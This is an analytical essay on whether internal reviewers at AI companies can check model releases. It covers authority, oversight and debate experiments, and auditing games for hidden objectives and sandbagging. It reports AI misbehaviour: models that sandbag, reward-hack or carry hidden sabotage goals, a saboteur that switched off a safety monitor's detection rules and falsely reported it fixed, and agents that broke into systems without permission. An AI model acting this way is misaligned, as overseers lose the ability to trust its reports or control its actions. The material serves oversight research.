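A chief executive who can ignore the verdict of a debate can also ignore a validator, an auditor or a safety reviewer. Some people therefore think companies worry too much about what reviewers know. In their view, reviewers often see the problem but cannot delay a release, make the developers produce evidence or get anyone senior to listen.

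Suppose a reviewer of the model that scored 52% on the biological weapons test notices that the developers never tried best-of-N sampling. Rerunning the test would take two weeks, and the company plans to release the model on Thursday. The reviewer already knows enough to object, but what happens next depends on whether the company has to wait for the new result before releasing the model.

A reviewer stops a flawed release only by finding the flaw and then winning the argument. In a hypothetical company where reviewers find 60% of serious flaws but win only 20% of the arguments, they stop 12% of flawed releases. Training that helped them find 80% of the flaws would raise that to 16%, while new powers that helped them win 40% of the arguments would raise it to 24%. A company whose reviewers find few flaws but win every argument should instead spend its money on training. But a company can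 change its rules in a week, and may need years to hire more experts. The bank regulators' idea of effective challenge already includes both standing and expertise, so the disagreement is mostly about which one reviewers lack more.

### Formal and real authority

The right to make a decision does not guarantee control over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They argued that real authority depends on who has the information.

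In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. Either can make the effort to find out what the projects are worth. A boss who finds out chooses freely. An uninformed boss usually does best to accept the proposal, because a blind choice could be disastrous and the subordinate wants at least some of the same things. If the boss learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate in effect makes the decision with probability (1 − E)e.

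A reviewer with a veto is in the boss's position. If the reviewer has time to investigate only six of the year's 30 releases, E is 20%. If the developers understand their own models 90% of the time, they effectively decide 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the releases, even though the reviewer formally makes the final decision. This figure understates the developers' control, because the boss in the model learns the facts independently. A reviewer who gets the facts from the developers may investigate all six releases and still see only evidence that supports release, in which case the veto has no effect even though everyone has followed the rules.

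Aghion and Tirole list overload and the urgency of the decision among the factors that affect a subordinate's real authority. A company could therefore strengthen its reviewers without changing their formal powers by giving each of them fewer releases to review or more time per release.

Formal authority also affects how much people try to learn. Suppose a careful investigation takes a reviewer ten days and has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw, and the reviewer thinks stopping a flawed release is worth 50 days' work. If the company always acts on the findings, the investigation is worth 15 days on average, so the reviewer does it. If the company acts on them only half the time, it is worth seven and a half, and the reviewer may as well skim the developers' report. This is probably the best theoretical argument for giving reviewers power before they know enough to use it well. But in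 the same model, subordinates show less initiative when the boss takes more control, so developers may put less work into their proposals if reviewers keep overturning them.

### Evidence from banks and university laboratories

In the largest study of reviewers' standing, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the strength and independence of the risk function at US bank holding companies, which are firms that own banks. The score drew on signs of status, such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. During the 2008 financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had lower tail risk (the risk of extreme losses), fewer bad loans and better share returns. Between 1995 and 2010, companies with higher scores went on to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets,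 all else equal.

Cautious companies might both respect their risk officers and avoid risky loans. In an earlier version covering 2000 to 2008, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) partly addressed this problem by comparing each company with itself over time and adjusting for its size, profitability, governance and chief executive's incentives. A company's constant caution therefore could not explain the result by itself. A new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and sold the risky loans in the same year still could, although the result held when the researchers tried to account for such effects.

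The study cannot separate the effects of authority and knowledge. A bank that pays its risk officer well probably attracts a better one, who may both understand the bank's positions and have the rank to object to them.

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015), an ethnographic study, compared two groups of safety professionals who oversaw compliance in the same university's laboratories. Such professionals often have formal authority but struggle to make scientists do what they ask. One group kept doing its own "scut work", the menial everyday jobs that regularly brought its members into the laboratories. They got to know the researchers and their work, and the researchers came to follow the group's instructions voluntarily. The other group outsourced these jobs and saw researchers mainly at annual inspections and training sessions. Researchers complained about this group to management, and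 it eventually lost its responsibility for them.

Huising argues that these findings cast doubt on how far expertise and professional identity produce authority. An AI company could apply the lesson with little effort by having reviewers keep the test logs or help run the routine evaluations every week. The reviewers would then meet the developers often and hear about problems before anyone writes a report. But two groups are a small sample, and it is easier to persuade a scientist to label a waste container than to persuade an executive to delay a product. Reviewers who depend on friendly relations may also become reluctant to spoil them.

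Risk managers at banks have to influence people more senior than themselves. Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years in *How do risk managers become influential?*. They studied how these managers built personal connections with decision-makers and engaged in "toolmaking", which means adopting, using and reworking tools for communicating about risk. An AI reviewer's tool might be a one-page chart showing how many points each elicitation technique adds to a score. Once executives expect to see that chart before every release, developers who skipped a technique have to explain why its result is missing. The study is evidence about how risk managers gain influence, not about whether that influence reduced the banks' losses.

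### Who can stop a release

In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework set out rules on who decides whether to release a dangerous model.

| Company | What reviewers contribute | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Specialists write a risk report and other staff criticise it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
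| OpenAI (April 2025) | The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A safety case for any model that reaches a dangerous level of ability | A corporate governance body |
| Microsoft (2025) | An assessment of the model and a recommendation | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |

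Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to a reviewer with a veto, since the officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models. But the officer also oversees the implementation of the company's responsible scaling policy, interprets the policy and makes sure it has enough resources, so they partly judge their own work.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. This gives internal critics two more bodies that can refuse, although the chief executive and the officer will presumably be the first to judge whether the argument about rivals plays a large enough part to require those approvals. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to ask for an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers.

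Anthropic has given up a rule that might have helped its reviewers more than the policy that replaced it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had committed to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with more flexible responses, partly because competitors might not stop. A junior reviewer needs only to show that the model has reached the threshold when the rule is fixed, but when the response is flexible, the reviewer also has to persuade executives that reaching it matters more than falling behind competitors.

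At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports from executives, may have more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve what the company does, including halting a release. The committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, whose directors are barred from considering shareholders' profits in such decisions. This gives the committee formal independence, but it still gets much of its information from the executives it oversees.

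OpenAI's rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company considered its Preparedness Framework unsuited to the systems it now builds. Executives can also reorganise the reviewers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

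Staff without a veto do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against the danger of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had gone into government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. These circumstances gave OpenAI's executives unusually strong reasons to listen, and the same objection might have failed without them.

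### Protection for staff who object

Reviewers who expect to lose their jobs for objecting have little real authority, whatever the rules allow. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. They can choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees raising safety concerns in public.

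OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company carries it out. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A reviewer can therefore find out whether executives overruled the group, which makes it harder for them to do so quietly.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) gives some of these protections legal force. Since January 2026 it has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes many internal reviewers. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or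 safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform their directors every quarter.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. A reviewer who can say only that nobody knows whether better elicitation would have raised the 52% score to 70% may not meet that standard. The law also protects reports that the company has broken the Act itself, which requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If the framework promised best-of-N sampling and the developers skipped it, the reviewer would have a much stronger case. A vague framework leaves employees with less to report, and if it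 gives the chief executive the final decision, overruling the reviewers is not a breach. Even when the law protects a reviewer's job, it does not require anyone to act on the objection.

### Power without understanding

Critics reply that more authority will not help reviewers who do not understand what they are reviewing, because those reviewers will either approve everything or block things arbitrarily.

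A reviewer who can veto releases but cannot tell which models are dangerous may rationally approve every model or block every model, depending on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose one in ten of the models that developers want to release is dangerous, blocking a safe model costs the company $10 million, and releasing a dangerous one costs $50 million. Approving a model then has an expected cost of $5 million, and blocking it $9 million, so the reviewer should approve every model. If releasing a dangerous model costs $200 million, approval has an expected cost of $20 million and the reviewer should block every model, including nine safe ones for every dangerous one. The company will probably take away the veto long before the reviewer has blocked that many.

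The calculation changes if the reviewer can hold a release until the developers run another test. If the delay and the test cost $2 million and the result shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, asking for the test is better in both cases than approving or blocking without it. Even a test that catches only half of the dangerous models, and never flags a safe one, lowers the expected cost in the $50 million case to $4.5 million, slightly less than approval. A limited right to delay a release and demand evidence therefore suits a less expert reviewer better than an absolute veto. Reviewers still need to know which test to ask for, but not how to run it.

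The critics are right that authority cannot help when nobody suspects a problem. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A reviewer who shared that estimate would have had no reason to use even an absolute veto.

The field studies also partly support the critics. The safety professionals who lost their responsibilities did so despite having formal authority. But the more successful group succeeded by learning how the laboratories worked from being in them, not by knowing more science than the researchers, and the risk managers in the two banks spent years working on their tools and connections. Reviewers seem to need some knowledge to use their authority effectively, but much of it is knowledge of the people and the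 daily work, which a company can give them by changing what they do each week.

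## Is checking an AI system easier than building it?

Reviewers who know the people and the daily work still have to decide whether the developers' claims are true. The five views disagree about how much skill this takes. A company can rely on safety cases, debates and auditors who have never trained a model if checking a claim is far easier than producing it, but it needs reviewers who could have built the system if checking is nearly as hard. Researchers have tested how hard checking is mainly by giving a weaker person or model a hard question and help from a stronger one, then counting how often the weaker one answers correctly.

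### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave non-experts an unreliable chatbot to help them answer questions. One group answered specialised exam questions. The other answered questions about stories that would take at least 15 minutes to read, with five minutes for each question. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model scored 66% at best, and people using the model scored 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Participants found it useful to cross-examine the model, for example by asking about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question.

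The experiment was very small, with five people in each group. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who did far better than the others without help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn when to trust the model.

A later reanalysis, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), made the result look less impressive. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, though they may also have asked more about the harder questions. Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People who questioned the model improved from about 56% to 71%, but would have scored 75% by always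 accepting its first answer.

Debate did better in a reading test reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AI models that could read a science-fiction story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, before judges who could not read it. The debaters could quote the story, and software showed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%. With only the question and the two possible answers, they scored 60% and 48%. With a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, they scored 78% and 54%.

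Khan and colleagues also made the experts more persuasive, which made model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they heard only one adviser. A company's reviews may therefore get worse if its developers get better at writing reports and nobody argues against them.

The judges in this test lacked information rather than skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judges saw everything the debaters saw but were weaker models. Debate beat a single adviser across all nine tasks. But it clearly beat the judge's unaided answer only on tasks where the judge could not see the source text, and on those tasks judges did best when they were allowed to read the text themselves. So giving reviewers a company's logs would probably work better than withholding the logs and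 holding a debate about them.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at advisers who argued for the answer they would have chosen, which is closer to what developers do. Judges found these advisers about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. In a debate, judges noticed wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected a few more of the right ones.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained larger models on labels produced by smaller ones. To measure success, they compared the results with how the larger models performed when trained on correct answers. For example, if the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels and 90% when trained on correct answers, the larger model has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

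On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at roughly GPT-2's level, and nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the larger models recovered only about 10%. This is the worst result for reviewers, because they make a similar kind of judgment when they decide whether a model's answer is acceptable.

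The larger models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, the main limits on this kind of training are the quality of the weak supervisor and the goal the strong model learns to pursue. A company that trains a model on its reviewers' labels therefore needs reviewers whose judgment is already fairly good.

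### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the newest large test with human judges, debate worked better than a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that most of them knew little about. About half started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while questioning a single adviser left it at about 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but having people discuss the debate together afterwards added nothing.

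At 58% accuracy, more than two in five verdicts were still wrong, on questions with only two possible answers. However, people's confidence helped identify which verdicts were right. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75% were correct, though only 28% of all verdicts were that confident. A company could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

Debates did not consistently help weaker AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. A company that wants to replace its human judges with a cheap model should test that model first.

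Style can sway human judges as well. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to exploit people's tendency to cling to what they hear first. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI model, so ordinary jargon may do less harm. Still, developers can write this way without meaning to mislead.

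Debate seems to help most when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them.

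A single critique provided almost all the benefit in these experiments, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a company could get much of the benefit of a debate from one independent written critique. The company would need a critic who knows more than the risk officer, and a risk officer who asks to see the failed run instead of just noting that the critic was worried.

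The weakest judges may do better when experts cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, these judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate when the experts settled their differences step by step, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. Stronger judges may learn from debates that weaker judges cannot follow.

What reviewers see before they decide also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking facts in another model's output. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately. A developers' report that opens by concluding that the risk is low could well cause the same over-reliance, so reviewers might want to read the test results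 first.

The strongest recent evidence for debate comes from using it in training. A model trained to please a weak judge may learn to win approval without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on hard mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while fewer were correct, but adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's best score was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with an answer key.

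But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A company that pays its challengers for winning could have the same problem.

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that a weak judge usually does better with two opposing experts than with one, particularly if the judge would otherwise lack information. It is less clear that debate works better than letting the judge study the evidence directly, and nobody has shown that debate makes a non-expert as reliable as an expert across the range of questions a reviewer faces.

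### How success falls as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much harder oversight becomes as a system grows more capable relative to its overseer. It used Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. If the overseer has rating G and the system has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). An overseer with the same rating as the system has a 50% chance of winning, which falls to 24% if the overseer is rated 200 points lower and 9% if it is rated 400 points lower.

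General ability does not translate directly into skill at oversight, so Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games. They then estimated how these ratings rise with the model's general rating, which they took from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Finally, they considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 60% of the time succeed together only 36% of the time. These are their estimates for a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps:

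| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model has put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, whereas an overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never win. The estimates also assume that the trends continue in a straight line, and Engels and colleagues asked the models to play these roles rather than training them to deceive. The estimates therefore don't mean that a company's reviewers have a 10% chance of finding a hidden fault.

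In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more likely to win. In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid the faults better. Both findings suggest a company can gain a good deal by improving its reviewers, even if the developers still understand the system better.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026), a small study, provides similar evidence. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, rewarding whatever answers a judge model accepted. With one judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled to a lesser extent. The judge's lead over the model did not clearly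 affect how quickly the model learned to fool it, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from the effect of its lead. In nearly all the pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model, so the study provides little evidence about reviewers who are far behind the system they are checking.

### From experiments to company reviews

In nearly all of these experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, and the researchers know which is right. Internal reviewers may never learn whether they were right, so they cannot easily discover which of their methods work. They also have to work out for themselves which sentences of a long report to doubt. The experiments test whether people can answer a question they are given, but a reviewer who has never heard of best-of-N sampling may not know to ask about it.

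The judges also had little at stake. Liu and colleagues offered a bonus of 50 cents for a correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants that they could earn an extra £6 if their way of questioning the model proved useful, but this made no significant difference to accuracy. Internal reviewers, by contrast, may have shares in the company and friends among the developers. This could make them more careful or more willing to be convinced, and these experiments don't show which.

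In other ways, reviewers have an advantage. The participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment spent about seven minutes on each question and could not ask for logs or run their own tests. A reviewer with two weeks and full access may do far better than the experiments suggest.

Many experiments also use answers that are wrong half the time, whereas competent developers are usually right. Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of claims correctly, whether the claims are true or false. If half of 100 claims are false, the reviewer objects to 50, and 40 of those objections are justified. If only five are false, the same reviewer objects to four of them and to 19 true ones, so fewer than one objection in five is justified. Developers would soon stop taking this reviewer seriously. Reviewers in a company therefore need either much better judgment than the experiments require or an easy way to test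 an objection before they raise it.

Ordinary reviews, like the experiments with a single adviser, usually have no one arguing the opposing side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier experiments with human advisers, in which judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Developers can obscure evidence by writing at length about the tests that went well.

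Reviewers can also check every step of an argument and still miss its main fault. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined AI solutions to advanced science problems for shortcuts that avoid the reasoning a problem is supposed to test. For example, a solution might find a number by testing values and halving the range each time, without doing any of the intended analysis. Every step is correct, so a judge looking for wrong steps finds nothing. AI judges also tended to miss shortcuts on problems they could not have solved themselves. Similarly, careful marking does not fix a written test that is a poor proxy for laboratory work.

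In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked real court cases for defects that should have prevented a judgment against a defendant who had not responded. An AI assistant made them more accurate and efficient overall. They relied on it too much at times but caught most of its mistakes. The study suggests looking for further gains in tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. However, court rules state what a valid case must contain, while no such list exists for a safe AI model.

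### Which claims are easy to check

Whether checking is easier than building depends on the claim. For the language model that scored 52% on the biological weapons test, when 70% would have signalled danger, the developers' claims range from trivial to check to impossible:

| Ease of checking | Developers' claim | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | The model scored 52% | Recount the marked answers |
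| Cheap | The developers ran every test the company requires | Compare the list with the computing logs |
| With effort | The marking was accurate | Ask a biologist to mark a random sample again |
| With effort | The elicitation techniques on the developers' list add less than 18 points | Have skilled testers rerun the questions with those techniques |
| With effort | The safeguards fail in fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary requests | Run about 30,000 representative tests and see no failures |
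| No known check | No technique that users may discover later would add 18 points | None, though one successful technique would refute the claim |
| No known check | The model did not underperform on purpose | None that is reliable |
| No known check | The model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested | None before release |

Reviewers need little technical skill for the quick checks, but someone still has to do them. One of the stronger judge models in Wang's study accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. All the earlier steps were right and the explanation was fluent, which may be why the model accepted it. People reading a polished report could make the same kind of mistake, so a company should probably have someone redo the sums rather than just read them.

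Experts still need to carry out the checks that take effort, but they don't necessarily need to judge the results. A chief risk officer can understand that a rerun produced 71%, but only a skilled tester could have done the rerun. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that a critic helps only by knowing more than the judge. A company with three skilled testers and 12 less technical reviewers could check most of these claims, but not if all 15 were less technical.

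More expertise helps less with claims that have no known check, because even the developers cannot verify them. Experts are more likely to refute such a claim, but they cannot confirm it. These claims matter most to the release decision. A reviewer might confirm the score, the marking and the logs, and feel that the review had gone well, while the case for release still depended on nobody finding a better way to question the model.

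Developers can sometimes replace a claim like this with one that reviewers can check. Instead of saying that no technique will ever add 18 points, they could promise to pay outsiders to look for one after the release, and to withdraw the model within a day if anyone finds it. Reviewers can inspect the contracts and run a drill to see whether the model can be withdrawn that quickly. But the new claim is weaker, since someone could misuse the model before the outsiders find the technique. The executives should know that they are accepting this risk.

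### An experiment with planted errors

Companies could learn more about their reviewers by planting errors in real release documents. In auditing games, one team similarly hides a flaw in a model and others look for it. A laboratory might take 40 reports on old models and have developers who will not take part in the reviews alter some of them. The developers could change a version number, remove a test run that scored 71%, or replace a strong elicitation method with a weak one and report the lower score. Reviewers would receive each report with the logs and the model, and would not know how many reports contained an error.

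The laboratory would then compare reviewers with different skills, such as people who could have built the model, engineers from other fields, and auditors with no technical training. Some would work alone, some would receive one independent critique, and some would judge a debate. The researchers would record errors found, time spent, and false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted error.

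To distinguish a group that finds 60% of errors from one that finds 40%, the researchers would need to give each group about 100 chances to find an error. If each reviewer read ten documents, five of which contained an error, each group would need about 20 reviewers, or somewhat more because one person's results tend to be similar. Few laboratories could spare 20 people who can build a leading model, so several might have to run the experiment together and use documents they were willing to share.

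If the auditors found nearly as many altered version numbers as the expert builders did, but far fewer weak elicitation methods, the company would know to use its experts to check elicitation. If one critique closed most of that gap, the company would not need an expert for every review. The result could also count against using expert reviewers, since people who have built many models may be quicker to assume that a familiar-looking report is correct.

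Planted errors are limited to mistakes that somebody thought of. To test reviewers on mistakes that nobody noticed at the time, the researchers could include a few unaltered reports whose conclusions later proved wrong, for instance because users found a much better way to get answers from the model. They would have to choose cases that the reviewers had not heard about, and these would be hardest to find for reviewers who know the field best.

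## Can access and AI tools make up for missing expertise?

AI laboratories already run similar experiments, called auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in the model itself rather than in its paperwork. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can measure how much better access or better tools help the auditors. A company can provide either much faster than it can hire experts.

Access can mean several things:

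| Access | What reviewers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Queries | Send the model prompts and read its answers |
| Records | Search the training data, the version log and earlier test runs |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Measure activity inside the model while it answers |
| Training | Train a copy of the model further and see how its behaviour changes |

Outside evaluators such as METR usually have to negotiate for any access beyond querying the model. A company can give its own reviewers all four kinds of access, though reviewers without technical training would need help to use the weights or train a copy of the model.

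### Auditing games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by reward hacking and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams that looked for the hidden objective found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, did not. This is limited evidence that access helps, because only one team lacked it. If access had made no difference and the teams were equally good, the single failure would still have fallen on that team one time in four.

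Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, which can start over as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the keys to winning were tools for searching the training data and for interpreting activity inside the model. This is better evidence that access helped, at least with this flaw.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set auditors a harder problem (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they scored lower on some tests than they could have. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A blue team of three or four people developed most of its methods in advance, then spent 160 person-hours on the models. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used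 probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It got two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses. One team and five models are too few to estimate a success rate. But these auditors had both technical skill and access to the weights, so reviewers without that skill should not expect access alone to be enough.

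In the game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question did restore its full performance. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so this was a poor way to tell which models were sandbagging, but a company deciding on a release may not need to tell them apart. For the model that scored 52% on the biological weapons test, a biologist could write one correct answer and a developer could train a copy on it. If the copy then scored 71%, the company should treat the model as dangerous, whether it had been hiding its ability or had just needed an example.

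If the copy scored 53%, the reviewers would have some evidence that the model had not underperformed on purpose, which they have no other reliable way to check. They should not rely on this evidence too heavily. Taylor and colleagues warn that the hidden abilities of their models, which the red team had trained to underperform, may be easier to uncover than those of a model that underperforms on purpose without such training.

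Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the company's pre-release audits would detect a model trained to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They used three saboteurs and two harmless models. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to examine the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% sure about each saboteur.

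Without the researcher, the agent's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of them. The researcher recovered it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It switched off all the monitor's detection rules and reported that the service was fixed. In another, the model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A reviewer with no technical training could have understood the second transcript, but probably not the first.

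However, Anthropic had not trained these saboteurs to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues expect much more difficulty with a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes. The only human auditor was also an expert, so the test does not show how a less skilled reviewer would have done with the same transcripts.

### What AI auditors can find

Anthropic's investigator agent found the hidden objective in the 2025 game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the copies had succeeded or failed independently, at least one of ten would have found the objective about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). So if Anthropic ran ten or more copies, either they often made the same mistakes or the combining step dropped some correct answers.

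Other agents did better at narrower jobs. One built tests for behaviours that a researcher had specified, and 88% of its attempts produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. Another searched for any worrying behaviour and found seven of the ten that researchers had planted, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic also cautions that it developed and tested the investigator on the same game, so the 42% may not carry over to other models.

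AuditBench compared the tools such an agent can use. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models. Their agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less and sometimes made the results worse. On the models that concealed their behaviour best, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

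The agent often made poor use of good tools. It left one unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it received another program's summaries of worrying transcripts, it followed their leads and explored less on its own. It found one behaviour, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs without the summaries but in only 37 with them. Sheshadri and colleagues think checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard.

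Reviewers may miss a problem even when they know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could only query the model detected nothing at the first three levels of information, and detection rose only modestly when they also knew whose interests the model served.

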